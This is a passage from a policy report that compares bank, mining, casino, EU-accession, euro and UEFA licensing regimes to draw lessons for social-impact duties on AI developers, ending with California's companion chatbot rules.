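Some regulators impose a social duty that lasts as long as the licence, then judge the holder by what it has done instead of trying to predict its social effects. Banks in the United States have had such a duty since 1977, and South African mining companies must carry out a government-approved social plan. Massachusetts legalised casinos in 2011 and required its regulator to study their effects. A lasting duty can fail if nobody recorded conditions at the start, the penalty does not fit the breach, or the regulator will not impose the penalty.

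### Grading banks

When US federal regulators review a bank merger or an application for a new bank, they must consider the "convenience and needs" of the community the bank would serve, which resembles a social criterion. Closing the last branch in a poor district would count against a merger, and bringing cheaper loans there would count in its favour. But regulators must decide before the merger happens, when they cannot yet check whether the banks will keep their promises.

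Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act in 1977 after complaints that banks were taking deposits from poor neighbourhoods and lending the money elsewhere. As Mondaq's *Here We Go Again* (2026) explains, the Act requires banks with insured deposits to help meet the credit needs of the areas they serve, particularly those of low- and moderate-income communities, small businesses and farms. Federal examiners review each bank's lending, investment and services and give it one of four grades, from "outstanding" to "substantial noncompliance". Regulators must take the bank's record into account when deciding certain applications from it, such as one to merge.

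Suppose three in ten families in a city have low or moderate incomes. One bank makes a tenth of its mortgages to such families, while other lenders in the city make a fifth of theirs. A bank examiner can see that the bank is behind its competitors without knowing the ideal share. The examiner can then ask why and allow for a good reason, such as the bank lending mostly to businesses. A regulator could grade AI companions similarly by comparing how many teenagers use each service after midnight. The method would miss a problem that all the services shared equally.

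A bad grade matters when a bank wants permission for something, such as buying a rival, but it does not close the bank or lead to a fine. A bank that plans to buy a rival therefore has a strong reason to earn a good grade, while one that is content with its present size has much less. The penalty's narrow reach makes it usable, because a regulator can hold up a merger without cutting off anyone's current account, whereas revoking the bank's charter would hurt all its customers.

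The great majority of banks pass, either because they lend more in order to pass or because examiners mark generously. The grades alone are not enough to tell which. The Act's effect on lending is also hard to isolate, because a bank may find it profitable to lend in poorer districts anyway, and other laws forbid discrimination against borrowers. Jesse Van Tol, who heads the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), says in the group's *OCC, FDIC propose another CRA revamp* (2026) that banks finance affordable housing "because of CRA", but this is weak evidence because the NCRC is an advocacy group that exists to defend the Act.

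### When banks outgrew their branches

Examiners judge a bank mainly on how it serves the areas around its branches. This made sense in 1995, when regulators last made a major joint revision that took effect, because most people borrowed from a bank they could walk into. A bank that now lends across the country through an app may have a single office, and examiners could give it a good grade for serving the city around that office even if it ignored poor borrowers everywhere else.

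The three federal agencies that supervise most banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), tried to fix this in October 2023. Under their new rule, examiners would have assessed some banks on retail lending far from any branch and counted deposit products as part of a bank's record. Trade associations sued in February 2024, arguing that the 1977 Act did not allow either change. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule the following month, before its main provisions applied, and examiners kept using the old rules.

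In July 2025 the agencies proposed to withdraw the 2023 rule and return to the 1995 regulations (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint proposal to rescind 2023 Community Reinvestment Act final rule*, 2025), but they never completed that plan together. In July 2026 the OCC and the FDIC moved to drop out of the appeal over the 2023 rule, and on 31 July they proposed a different revision (Orrick, *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them. It was close to repealing the 2023 rule separately, according to Law360's *Fed Nears CRA Rule Repeal As FDIC, OCC Exit 5th Circ. Fight*. Similar banks may therefore end up with different duties if they have different supervisors.

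The July proposal would raise the asset threshold for a large bank from about $1.6 billion to $10 billion. Only 86 of the roughly 3,577 banks the two agencies supervise would then face the full examination, which has separate tests of lending, investment and services. Banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion would take two tests, on lending and on community development, which includes financing affordable housing. They would need to pass only the lending test, so a bank could neglect affordable housing and still earn a satisfactory grade overall.

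The agencies say they want to cut the burden on banks, particularly community banks, and they have a fair argument. The 86 large banks hold more than 85% of the industry's assets, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Propose A New—but More Familiar—CRA Framework*, so most of the money would stay under the full tests. But that would do little for a town where the only banks are small. Van Tol says hundreds of banks would lose the obligation to invest and hundreds more would have a weaker one. In September, Sanneh (2026) reported in *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite* that House Democrats had asked for more time to comment on the proposal, which runs to more than 400 pages. The original deadline was 13 October.

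The OCC and the FDIC are also seeking a final court judgment that would prevent future rules from assessing retail lending away from branches. If they get it, a later administration that wanted to count online lending would probably need Congress to amend the Act.

Since 2020, regulators have adopted or proposed four versions of these rules, and examiners still use the 1995 framework. The duty has survived, but its rules were written for an older kind of bank. An AI company has no branches, so a law modelled on the bank charter, as Representative Jayapal's framework proposes, would have to define which communities a developer serves. It would also need a way to update that definition that is harder for each new administration to reverse.

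### The houses at Marikana

A company that wants a mining right in South Africa must submit a social and labour plan, a set of written commitments to its workers and the communities near the mine. Power and Gwanyanya (2017) place these plans within a wider effort to address the legacy of colonialism and apartheid, when mines housed black migrant workers in single-sex hostels. The plans cover housing, local infrastructure, skills and economic empowerment (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). Under the Mineral and Petroleum Resources Development Act of 2002, the plan is an entry criterion, because the Department of Mineral Resources has to approve it before granting the right, and the company must then comply with it as a condition of the licence.

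In 2006 two subsidiaries of the platinum producer Lonmin submitted a joint plan for their mine at Marikana, north-west of Johannesburg. They promised to phase out the hostels by converting 114 blocks into flats for single workers and families, and to build 5,500 houses, all by September 2011. The two promises depended on each other because each hostel unit, which had slept eight or 16 men, would become a home for one worker or one family. About seven in eight residents would lose their beds, and the new houses were meant for them.

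The Marikana Commission of Inquiry (2015), relying mostly on Lonmin's own documents, found that Lonmin's subsidiaries had built three show houses and converted 29 hostel blocks by the end of the 2009 financial year, when they should have finished 3,200 houses and converted 70 blocks. Lonmin then carried out what it called a review, citing the financial crisis. It cut that year's target to three show houses and gave itself a score of 100% for meeting it. It also decided that in future it would build only for workers who could get a mortgage, and only once 50 of them had applied. The law allowed changes to the plan only with the department's written consent, which the companies never requested.

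In August 2012 a strike over pay at the mine turned violent. About 44 people died, including 34 mineworkers whom the police shot on 16 August. The inquiry, led by the retired judge Ian Farlam, strongly condemned the strikers' attacks on security guards and other workers, and found that the police should not have tried to disperse the strikers that day. It also found that Lonmin's failure to build the houses had created "an environment conducive to the creation of tension".

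Lonmin's lawyer argued that the houses would have made no difference, because the company employed 28,000 people and most would still have lacked decent homes. Lawyers for the inquiry replied, using Lonmin's own figures, that about a quarter of its 23,044 lower-grade migrant workers had decent housing in 2012, and that 54% would have had it if the company had kept its promises. The remaining workers could also have seen that their turn was coming. These figures don't prove that the houses would have prevented the strike, which was about wages, but they rebut the claim that the houses were too few to matter.

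Lonmin also said that it could not afford the houses. The inquiry found this untrue and, because the obligation was binding, irrelevant. The houses would have cost R665 million, roughly $90 million at the time. Between 2007 and 2011 the two subsidiaries paid $607 million in dividends to their owners and more than R1.3 billion in "marketing commission" to other parts of the group. Lonmin replied that shareholders had put in even more money through share issues, but the inquiry noted that they had received shares in return. The inquiry also rejected Lonmin's argument that the plan required it only to help workers find mortgages. The company's annual reports to the department had described a duty to build.

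The department knew about the breach three years before the killings. An official audit in September 2009 recorded that Lonmin had built only three of the 3,200 houses it should have built. According to Lonmin's 2010 sustainability report, the "principal risk" from failing to deliver on housing was the possible withdrawal of its mining licences, but they were not withdrawn. The inquiry pointed out that the department could have gone to court for an order requiring Lonmin to build the houses, a much milder remedy than closing a mine.

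It could not find out why the department had not done so, because the president had removed government departments from its terms of reference in 2014. It could only recommend that somebody investigate the department's "apparent failure" to monitor the housing promises. The audit suggests that the larger failure came after the monitoring. Officials may have hesitated because the ultimate penalty would have hurt the 28,000 employees as well as the shareholders.

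A smaller penalty that applied automatically might have worked better. If the department had made Lonmin pay the R665 million into a fund in yearly instalments, a missed payment would have been obvious at once, and the state could have used the money to build. The company would have had no reason to invent an easier target.

### After the inquiry

Enforcement began seven years after the audit and 15 months after President Jacob Zuma released the inquiry's report. The department formally ordered Lonmin to produce a detailed housing plan on 23 September 2016, according to the South African Government's *Government joins the nation in remembering the Marikana tragedy*. That December, Zuma said the company might lose its mining rights if it did not comply, according to Engineering News' *Lonmin must improve housing plan or face losing its mining rights*.

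By then Lonmin had largely finished converting the hostels, the part of the plan that displaced people. A study quoted in Mining Weekly's *We made significant progress in Marikana, says Lonmin* found that Lonmin had added only 500 apartments by 2017. About one in five of its employees lived in decent housing three years after the inquiry's report, according to GroundUp's *Marikana workers live in dire conditions three years after Farlam report*. The state built some of the housing itself on land Lonmin had donated, but people illegally occupied all 511 finished units before officials could hand them over (Creamer Media, 2022).

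Marikana was an extreme case of a common problem. A campaign group for mining communities studied 11 companies over three years and found that all had missed commitments in their plans, according to GroundUp's *Mining companies are breaking their promises*. The department said in a reply published by People's Assembly that it had carried out 237 inspections of social and labour plans in 2022/23 and issued directives to companies that fell short. It added that it could suspend, cancel or refuse to renew a mining right if a company continued to ignore its plan.

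The number of inspections is weak evidence of whether anybody built the houses, since the 2009 audit at Marikana was an inspection too. According to the Parliament of South Africa, one member of a parliamentary committee proposed an independent body to monitor the plans. Such a body could publish each company's progress against its original targets, which would make it harder for a company to be the sole judge of its own progress, but it would still depend on the department to act.

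### Casinos in Massachusetts

Massachusetts expected casinos to bring both jobs and trouble. Under its Expanded Gaming Act of 2011, a company seeking a casino licence first had to sign an agreement with the town or city where it wanted to build. The agreement set out what the company would pay the community and how the two sides would deal with foreseeable problems, such as traffic. Residents then voted on the project, and the state could not license it if they voted no.

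Because residents vote, nobody has to prove harm or show a court that their reasons are sound. Residents can weigh new jobs against busier roads without measuring both in a common unit. The agreement holds the company to its promises after the vote, when they would otherwise lose their force. But people in the next town get some of the traffic and have no vote. The arrangement also needs a site, so it could work for a data centre but not for a chatbot that people use everywhere.

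The Act also requires the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, which licenses the casinos, to set an annual research agenda on their social and economic effects. In March 2013 the commission chose a University of Massachusetts team to run a study called Social and Economic Impacts of Gambling in Massachusetts (SEIGMA). The first venue, a slot-machine parlour in Plainville, did not open until 2015, so the researchers had more than a year to record conditions beforehand. MGM Springfield followed in 2018 and Encore Boston Harbor, in Everett, in 2019.

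*Social & Economic Impacts of Casino Introduction to Massachusetts* (Williams, 2024) describes the design and puts the cost at over $17.5 million across 11 years. The team surveyed 9,578 adults across the state in 2013 and 2014 and another 6,293 in 2021 and 2022. It also surveyed one group of people five times from 2013 to 2019, 2,989 of whom remained at the end. Following the same people can show whether individuals developed a gambling problem, which two separate surveys cannot. The team added police and traffic records, asked new casino employees about their previous jobs, and compared each host community with similar places that had no casino within 25 miles.

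### What the casino study found

Gambling problems did not become more common between the two statewide surveys. Problem gamblers made up 2.0% of adults in the first and 1.4% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance, and the share at risk of a problem was 8.4% and then 8.5%. In the group that the team followed over time, however, the share with a problem rose from 2.5% to 3.7% by 2019. The rise began before the Springfield casino opened, and much of it came from people relapsing after an earlier recovery.

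These numbers don't necessarily mean that casinos are harmless. According to *Social and Economic Impacts of Casino Introduction to Massachusetts* (Volberg, Williams and colleagues, 2024), most residents likely to develop a gambling problem had probably already had the chance, because people had been driving to casinos in Connecticut and Rhode Island since the early 1990s. In the first survey, 21.5% of adults had visited a casino in the past year, all of them outside the state. In the second, only 15.7% had visited one anywhere.

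In the University of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts study sheds new light on gambling behaviors*, Rachel Volberg, who leads the study, also credits the protections that legislators wrote into the law. Other governments could copy those protections, but not the 20 years of casinos across the state line that are the other explanation.

The sources of casino revenue did change. Volberg and colleagues estimate that problem gamblers and people at risk accounted for 74% of casino revenue from residents before the casinos opened and 90% in 2021 and 2022, although they made up only 9.9% of adults. The estimate has weaknesses, partly because only about a quarter of the people approached answered the second survey, which included just 84 problem gamblers. The share would also rise if occasional visitors stopped coming, even if heavy gamblers spent no more. Still, a regulator that tracked only the number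 of problem gamblers would have missed the study's most troubling result. A regulator of AI companions could make the same mistake by counting dependent users without measuring how much of a company's income came from them.

The number of jobs attributed to the casinos depends on what is counted. Economic models estimate that the three casinos support about 18,500 full-time jobs, including those at suppliers and in the wider economy. Between 4,400 and 5,000 people work in the casinos. About 75% of them left another full-time job to work there, and only about 1,100 had been unemployed, working part-time or holding several jobs. An official who had to justify a casino before it opened could honestly have cited a forecast of any of these numbers. Wages matter too, and fewer than four in ten casino employees earn enough to live on in their county, although the share is generally lower in hotels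 and restaurants.

The casinos keep in the state some spending that used to go to neighbouring states, and they paid about $330 million in tax on their gambling revenue in the 2023 financial year. Some of that tax goes to a public health fund and a fund that helps communities cope with the casinos' effects. Local economies changed less than the totals suggest. Jobs and household income grew faster in Everett, which has the largest casino, than in similar places, but no social or economic measure moved in the same direction in all three host communities.

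Crime did not rise overall. Property crime fell in all three areas around the casinos, by 14% to 27%. Violent crime fell around Springfield and Everett but rose by 8.4% around Plainville, from about 870 offences a year to 943. Some offences plausibly connected with gambling increased, such as fraud around Plainville and Springfield, and theft from vehicles around Everett. Each casino also became one of the places in its community with the most crime and calls for police.

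Crime fell across the state over the same years, so a fall near a casino does not show that the casino had no effect. The comparison around Everett also covers only the first six months after the opening, before the pandemic. Statewide, recorded illegal gambling offences nearly tripled, from 23 in 2018 to 65 in 2019, but the numbers are small and the increase may partly reflect where police were looking.

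Volberg and colleagues recommend ways to make casinos less dependent on vulnerable customers. Casinos could send automatic alerts to people whose gambling becomes risky, limit how much cash they can withdraw, and stop rewarding those who spend most. Some customers could set a limit before they start, and relatives could ask a casino to exclude a family member. The recommendations do not bind casinos, though a regulator could make most of them licence conditions. The study provides the baseline that many regimes lack, but its findings do not trigger any penalty, whereas banks face graded consequences.

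SEIGMA's summary warns against applying the results to sports betting and online gambling, where residents have had less exposure and the risk of harm is probably much greater. The researchers want a comparable study of both. Massachusetts legalised sports betting in 2022, and calls to its gambling helpline rose that year.

A frontier regulator would face the same problem with chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already use them and it is too late to survey those people before their first use. It could still collect a baseline before a company offered a new kind of product, such as a companion for young children, or before a school system introduced one. Massachusetts had two years between choosing its researchers and opening its first casino. AI companies release new models every few months, so a regulator would have to start the survey long before it knew which product it would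 study.

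## Joining the European Union, the euro and European football

The European Union (EU) sets conditions for countries that want to join and further conditions for members that want to adopt the euro. UEFA, which governs European football, sets the licensing rules for clubs that play in its competitions. In each case the original conditions were mainly legal, economic or technical. Social conditions came later or only in part, and some are much more binding than others.

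### The Copenhagen criteria

In June 1993 the EU's heads of government, meeting in Copenhagen as the European Council, agreed that countries in central and eastern Europe could join once they met certain conditions (European Council, 1993). A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It needs a working market economy that can withstand competition from the rest of the EU. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, which in practice means adopting and enforcing all EU law.

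None of these conditions mentions unemployment, poverty or emigration. Workers appear only in a later passage on aligning the candidates' laws with the EU's. The leaders gave priority there to laws affecting competition, and added the protection of workers, the environment and consumers in preparation for accession.

The political condition is broader than anything in the American texts on frontier AI because it covers how a society governs itself. Officials assess the country as it is before entry, when they can examine its elections and courts, and do not try to predict how membership will change it. A similar test for an AI developer would look at how the company is run, as Representative Jayapal's charter framework would, but not at what later happened to its users.

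The leaders did consider one consequence of admission, the EU's own "capacity to absorb new members" without losing momentum. A candidate could therefore meet every other condition and still have to wait because the existing members were not ready, which it could do very little about. The AI equivalent would be to refuse a developer a licence because the labour market could not absorb another office assistant.

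### Social policy in the accession talks

Negotiators divide EU law into 33 chapters, and chapter 19 covers social policy and employment. Every member state has to agree before a chapter can close, and a country cannot join until all the chapters have closed. The social chapter can therefore delay membership just as the competition chapter can.

Montenegro, the most advanced candidate, had opened all 33 chapters by the summer of 2026. On 14 July it provisionally closed the chapters on competition and customs, bringing the number closed to 18, according to European Western Balkans' *Montenegro closes two more chapters with EU, reaches 18 out of 33* (2026). Chapter 19 was still open. The Government of Montenegro's *Significant Progress of Montenegro in Innovation, Human Resources, Information Society* describes an earlier meeting with EU officials, held mainly to prepare for closing it. Montenegro's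 prime minister wanted to close every chapter by the end of the year and join in 2028, according to *EU and Montenegro close accession negotiations on freedom of movement of workers* (2026), a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Closure is provisional because the EU may reopen a chapter, and its officials keep checking whether the candidate applies the rules.

Chapter 19 is mostly a legal test. Officials compare the candidate's rules on matters such as workplace safety and equal treatment with the EU's minimum standards, and look at whether its inspectors can enforce them. A country with good enough laws and inspectors could close the chapter on social policy even if a quarter of its young people were unemployed, while a country with full employment but no rules on asbestos could not. This is fair to candidates, because a parliament can pass a safety law but cannot guarantee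 full employment.

The EU goes further by tying money to reforms. Western Balkan candidates have drawn up Reform Agendas, which include steps on education and employment, and the EU pays them instalments from a €6 billion facility as they complete the steps. A government that misses a step loses a payment, so officials can penalise it without blocking the country's membership. South African officials had no penalty as easy to use against Lonmin, the company that failed to build the houses at Marikana. But the steps are mostly reforms, such as setting up a training scheme, and a government can complete that step even if the scheme helps nobody find a job.

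### After the enlargement of 2004

Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004, eight of them formerly communist, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Their citizens gained the right to work anywhere in the EU, although existing members could restrict access to their labour markets for up to seven years. Britain, Ireland and Sweden let workers from the 2004 entrants in immediately, and hundreds of thousands of people moved to Britain and Ireland.

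The negotiators had foreseen migration mainly as a risk to workers in the richer countries. The restrictions did not help a Lithuanian town whose nurses left for Dublin. The EU's regional funds for poorer areas could help the town by paying for roads, training and similar projects, but they could not bring the nurses back.

It is hard to say whether the town's loss should have counted against admission. The nurses chose to leave and presumably earned more, and some sent money home, but the people who stayed may have waited longer for treatment. Refusing to admit Lithuania in order to protect those people would have denied the nurses a freedom that most of them wanted. It is also hard to attribute the loss to admission, because people had been leaving eastern Europe since the early 1990s, and many also left Albania and Moldova, which are still outside the EU.

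Income figures look much better. According to the European Commission, Bulgaria's GDP per head (the value of its output divided by its population), adjusted for price differences, rose from 38.4% of the EU average in 2006 to 68% in 2025. This does not prove that membership caused the rise, and emigration can also push the figure up. If a country of ten million people loses one million and its output falls by 5%, output per head rises by about 6%.

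GDP per head is an average, so it also doesn't show how gains are distributed. The Commission warned in the same report that economic activity and essential services were concentrating in Bulgaria's cities, which could widen regional gaps. An official who judged enlargement by GDP per head alone could call it a success even if villages had lost their schools and doctors.

### The conditions for adopting the euro

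EU members that want to adopt the euro must meet a second set of conditions, which governments agreed in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The European Commission's *Bulgaria meets criteria to join the euro area on 1 January 2026* (2025) refers to four "nominal convergence criteria", meant to ensure that a country's economy is ready for the euro. They cover inflation, public finances, long-term interest rates and the exchange rate. The figures for Bulgaria come from The Sofia Globe's *EC, ECB convergence reports say Bulgaria ready to join euro area* and from Agence Europe, which both reported on the official assessments.

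| Condition | Limit | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | No more than 1.5 percentage points above the three best performers in the EU, which gave a limit of 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Budget deficit | 3% of GDP | 3.0% in 2024 |
| Public debt | 60% of GDP, or falling towards it fast enough | 25.1% forecast for 2025 |
| Long-term interest rate | No more than 2 percentage points above the same three countries, which gave a limit of 5.1% | 3.9% |
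| Exchange rate | At least two years in the EU's exchange rate mechanism without severe strain | In the mechanism since July 2020 |

For years Bulgaria had met all the conditions for adopting the euro except inflation, and it then met that one by a tenth of a percentage point. The European Central Bank gave a positive assessment on 4 June 2025 (ECB, 2025), and Bulgaria became the 21st country to use the euro on 1 January 2026.

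Officials exercised judgement even with criteria that could be expressed as single numbers. A deficit slightly above 3% does not automatically disqualify a country, because the legal test is whether EU governments have formally decided that its deficit is excessive. Italy and Belgium were among the first countries to adopt the euro, although each had a debt larger than its annual output.

None of the conditions for joining the euro concerns employment or poverty. A country with low inflation, modest debts and 20% unemployment could join. The Commission also considers other factors, such as the balance of payments. Economic.bg's *ECB and EC approve introduction of the euro in Bulgaria* reported the ECB's remark that Bulgaria's unit labour costs (what employers pay in wages for each unit they produce) had risen much faster than the euro area's. Officials therefore consider wages as a possible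 threat to competitiveness, but do not have to consider whether people can live on them.

### Should the euro have an employment test?

There is a purely economic case for including a labour market measure in the euro's entry conditions. A country that adopts the euro gives up its own interest rate and can no longer devalue its currency. If its exports collapse, it has to adjust through lower wages, job losses or emigration, so the condition of its labour market affects whether it can cope. Greece adopted the euro in 2001, and more than a quarter of its workforce was unemployed at the worst point of its debt crisis. Economists disagree about how much of that unemployment the euro caused, but the entry conditions contained no measure of how well Greek workers could withstand such a shock.

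The deficit limit can also conflict with social aims. Bulgaria's deficit rose from 2% of GDP in 2023 to 3% in 2024, so a government that wanted to qualify for the euro had a strong reason not to increase benefits, even if many people needed them.

The best defence of the conditions, though, is that their purpose is narrow. They protect countries that share a currency from a new member with runaway prices or debts, and poverty in one member does not raise prices in another. Governments keep control of pensions, benefits and most labour law after they adopt the euro, so they can reduce poverty whichever currency they use. A poverty limit would mostly keep out poorer countries without making them richer. Staying out would not have given Bulgaria much more freedom either, because it had tied its currency, the lev, to the euro long before it applied.

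This defence is a convincing argument against a poverty test but a weaker one against a labour-market test. A member that cannot recover from a recession may need loans from the others, as Greece did, so its unemployment concerns them too.

The EU could probably have added a condition of this kind without amending the treaty, because it has already added others that way. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2025 on Bulgaria* (2025) describes a reinforced approach under which applicants now make policy commitments to enter the exchange rate mechanism. According to the Commission, Bulgaria made further commitments after entering the mechanism, in four areas related to its institutions and business environment, such as insolvency and money laundering. Officials could have asked for a commitment on youth unemployment in the same way. They would then have had to decide whether a training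 law was enough or whether young people had to find jobs.

### Employment guidelines and social rights

In 1997, while the first countries were preparing for the euro, EU governments agreed in the Treaty of Amsterdam to treat employment as a matter of common concern. The EU gained the power to issue guidelines and recommendations on employment, but not to fine a country for high unemployment. In 2017 EU leaders proclaimed the European Pillar of Social Rights, 20 principles on subjects such as fair wages, training and minimum income. Neither the treaty nor the Pillar changed the conditions for adopting the euro.

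Officials monitor the guidelines and the principles through the yearly Joint Employment Report, according to a 2026 European Commission recommendation. Since 2024 they have also used a Social Convergence Framework. They first screen all 27 members with a set of indicators on jobs, skills and social policy (European Commission, 2025). They then look more closely at the countries they consider at risk of falling behind, using wider evidence and considering what each government has done or plans to do.

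Bulgaria's case shows how separate the two assessments are. In May 2024 it was one of the seven countries that the Commission examined in the second stage, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes an analysis of social convergence in seven Member States* (2024). Thirteen months later the Commission found Bulgaria ready for the euro. In April 2026, less than four months after adopting the euro, Bulgaria was again on the list, which now had nine countries. The Brussels Times' *EU flags nine nations facing stark risks to social progress divergence* names all nine. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Trade union inputs to the SCF 2026* (2026) describes Bulgaria's selection "for yet another year" as a sign of persistent economic and social problems, but acknowledges that some indicators have improved.

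The Commission was consistent, because it was answering two different questions. Bulgaria's place on the 2026 list does not show that the euro harmed anyone, since the first stage of that review took place before Bulgaria adopted the currency. The lists are also weak evidence that enlargement left the newer members behind. Five of the seven countries on the 2024 list had joined the EU in 2004 or 2007, but only four of the nine on the 2026 list had, and Spain and Italy were on both.

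If a euro country runs an excessive deficit, the EU can open a procedure that may end in a fine, while its government can expect only a study, a discussion with officials and perhaps a recommendation if its poverty rate rises. But unlike any entry test, the yearly study covers countries that joined long ago. A regular review of AI developers would likewise cover those already in the market, such as OpenAI and Google.

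### UEFA's social criteria

Football is a closer parallel to AI licensing, because UEFA's system admits companies rather than countries. A club that qualifies on results for the Champions League, or for one of the two lesser European competitions, also needs a licence. The national association, or sometimes its league, decides whether to grant one under UEFA's rules. The licence lasts one season.

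UEFA replaced the 2018 edition of those rules in April 2022, according to a UEFA circular (2022). The new edition included criteria on what UEFA then called football social responsibility. Each club had to appoint an officer for the subject, adopt a strategy, and have policies on equality, racism, child protection, access for disabled people, and the environment.

UEFA described the appointments as compulsory, but a club could not lose its licence for failing to make one. In workshop slides, UEFA (2023) classed them all as "B criteria". A club that failed them would get a sanction from its national association's own list, such as a caution, a fine or an order to fix the problem by a set date.

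This changed two years later, when the 2024 edition stated that a club without a strategy or an officer "will" be refused a licence, according to UEFA's *Key amendments document* (2024). UEFA wanted to push clubs to invest more in the subject. The five policies kept their weaker status, and the current rules for men's clubs, set out in the Spanish football federation's circular *Modificación del Reglamento de Licencia UEFA de Clubes Masculinos y Sostenibilidad Financiera* (RFEF, 2026), keep this division.

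| What a men's club must have in 2026 | UEFA's category | If the club fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stadium that meets UEFA's standards | Infrastructure | No licence |
| No overdue debts to other clubs, employees or tax authorities | Financial | No licence |
| Youth players who can attend compulsory schooling | Sporting | No licence |
| A social and environmental strategy | Social and environmental | No licence |
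| An officer responsible for that strategy | Personnel | No licence |
| An anti-racism policy | Social and environmental | Sanction |
| A child protection policy | Social and environmental | Sanction |
| A disability access officer | Personnel | Sanction |

A men's club can therefore lose its licence for failing some of the social criteria, but not others. This is slightly odd, because the strategy has to cover the same five areas as the policies. A club cannot enter the Champions League without a strategy on racism, but it can enter without an anti-racism policy if it accepts the sanction.

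Women's clubs face weaker rules. In 2023 they did not need a sustainability officer to enter the Women's Champions League. They now do under UEFA's *Article 39 Social and environmental sustainability officer*, but according to UEFA's *Article 18 General*, a women's club without one gets only a sanction. UEFA may have been reluctant to add costs for clubs that are often much poorer than the men's.

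### How strictly anyone checks

UEFA gave the greatest force to the two requirements that are easiest to check. An assessor can read a strategy and telephone an officer, but would find it much harder to establish whether a club treats its black supporters fairly. The rules require a club to "implement" its strategy, so an association could in principle refuse a club that had not carried out its strategy. However, UEFA lets each association decide how to check the social criteria, while it prescribes in detail how to check accounts and debts.

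No refusal on these grounds has become widely known. Perhaps the clubs comply in substance, or perhaps almost any club can write a document and give someone a job title by the deadline. Outsiders would have trouble telling which, because associations must keep clubs' submissions confidential.

According to UEFA's *CFCB concludes monitoring of overdue payables for 2025/26*, its financial control body took action against seven clubs with overdue debts during the 2025/26 season. It fined six of them a total of €600,000, with fines ranging from €10,000 for Athletic Club in Spain to €200,000 each for CFR Cluj in Romania and Ballkani in Kosovo. Four of the six also received suspended bans. Dinamo Batumi, a Georgian club, had already received a suspended ban, and UEFA barred it from the next European competition for which it qualifies in the following three seasons. The club could still appeal to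 the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

After admitting clubs, UEFA monitors only their finances. During the season it checks their debts, losses and spending on players. It has set a scale of fines for clubs that spend too large a share of their income on their squads, but has no equivalent scale for social failings.

Some social protections are fully enforced because UEFA classes them as financial, sporting or legal criteria rather than social ones. The ban on overdue debts covers the unpaid wages of players and of staff such as coaches and physiotherapists, so a physiotherapist whose club stops paying her may benefit more from this financial criterion than from any of the social ones. The sporting criteria cover the schooling of youth players. Since 2024, the legal criteria have also required a club to own its crest, name and colours, which supporters care about a great deal. These rules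 work because an assessor can look for an unpaid bill, a timetable or a trademark. An AI regulator could check a few social concerns in the same way, such as whether a company sells AI companions to children below a fixed age.

The social criteria also focus on the club's own staff, players and supporters. They do not cover the effect of a betting company's name on the shirts of a team that millions of children watch. This keeps the requirements within the club's control but leaves out the widest effects of professional football. A similar rule for AI would require each developer to appoint an officer for social effects and publish a strategy. All the large developers could meet it within a month, regardless of how AI was affecting trainee accountants.

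The way UEFA introduced its criteria may be more useful to an AI regulator than the criteria themselves. UEFA started with sanctions and gave national associations guidance, including a template for the officer's job description, before it made two of the requirements a condition of the licence. This gave clubs time to learn what the rules meant. Because the licence expires every season, UEFA can also tighten a criterion for every club at once, and an association can refuse to renew a licence instead of having to revoke it.

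UEFA's procedure is fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026. UEFA tells associations to provide written reasons, a right to be heard and an appeal to an independent body. The club bears the burden of proof, which is manageable when the proof is a signed contract or a bank statement.

Refusal is also a moderate penalty in football. A club that loses its European licence misses a season of international matches and the income from them, but it still plays in its national league. Refusing an AI developer a licence to operate would be far harsher. The nearest equivalent to UEFA's penalty would be to keep the developer out of one market, such as government contracts or products for schools, while letting it sell everything else.

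## Sorting social effects into entry tests, continuing duties and general law

A social effect belongs in an entry test only if an authority can foresee it before release and trace it to the applicant, and the applicant can change it. Many effects appear only after release, but officials can still trace them to one company that can reduce them. These suit a continuing licence condition, with monitoring and a stated result that triggers a review. An effect that comes from the whole industry is better left to tax, labour or competition law.

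The size of an effect also matters. A writing app that slightly worsened children's spelling could meet all three conditions, yet few people would want an authority to refuse it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, sorts risks by urgency and by how widespread, lasting and reversible the harm could be. It recommends tests before deployment for urgent risks with severe consequences, and long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly, such as those on jobs. This sorting helps an official decide how much an effect matters, but not whether a particular company should answer for it. The committee also sets no numerical thresholds, so somebody still has to decide how large a harm must be to count.

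| Effect | Can officials foresee it? | Can they attribute it to one developer? | Can the developer change it? | Where it mostly belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage dependence on AI companions | Partly, through trials | Usually | Yes | Entry test and licence conditions |
| A model's ability to persuade | Yes, through experiments | Yes | Partly | Entry test |
| A shift in public opinion | No | Rarely | Partly | General law, except for a one-sided assistant |
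| Fewer jobs for beginners | Poorly | Rarely | A little | Tax, benefits and labour law |
| Concentration of power | As a company grows | Yes | Partly | Competition law and licence conditions |

### Teenage dependence

Dependence is the best candidate for an entry test, because a company can run a trial before launch and change the features that cause it. California has come close to such a test without a licence. Its SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

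National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the state's new duties for companion chatbot companies, most of which apply from July 2027. Before a company offers children a new or substantially modified companion, even one that runs on a rented model, it must assess the risks and document how it will reduce them. By default, a child may use the companion for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Independent auditors must check the company by January 2029, or before launch if it enters the market later, and then every two years. The company doesn't need approval to launch, but prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

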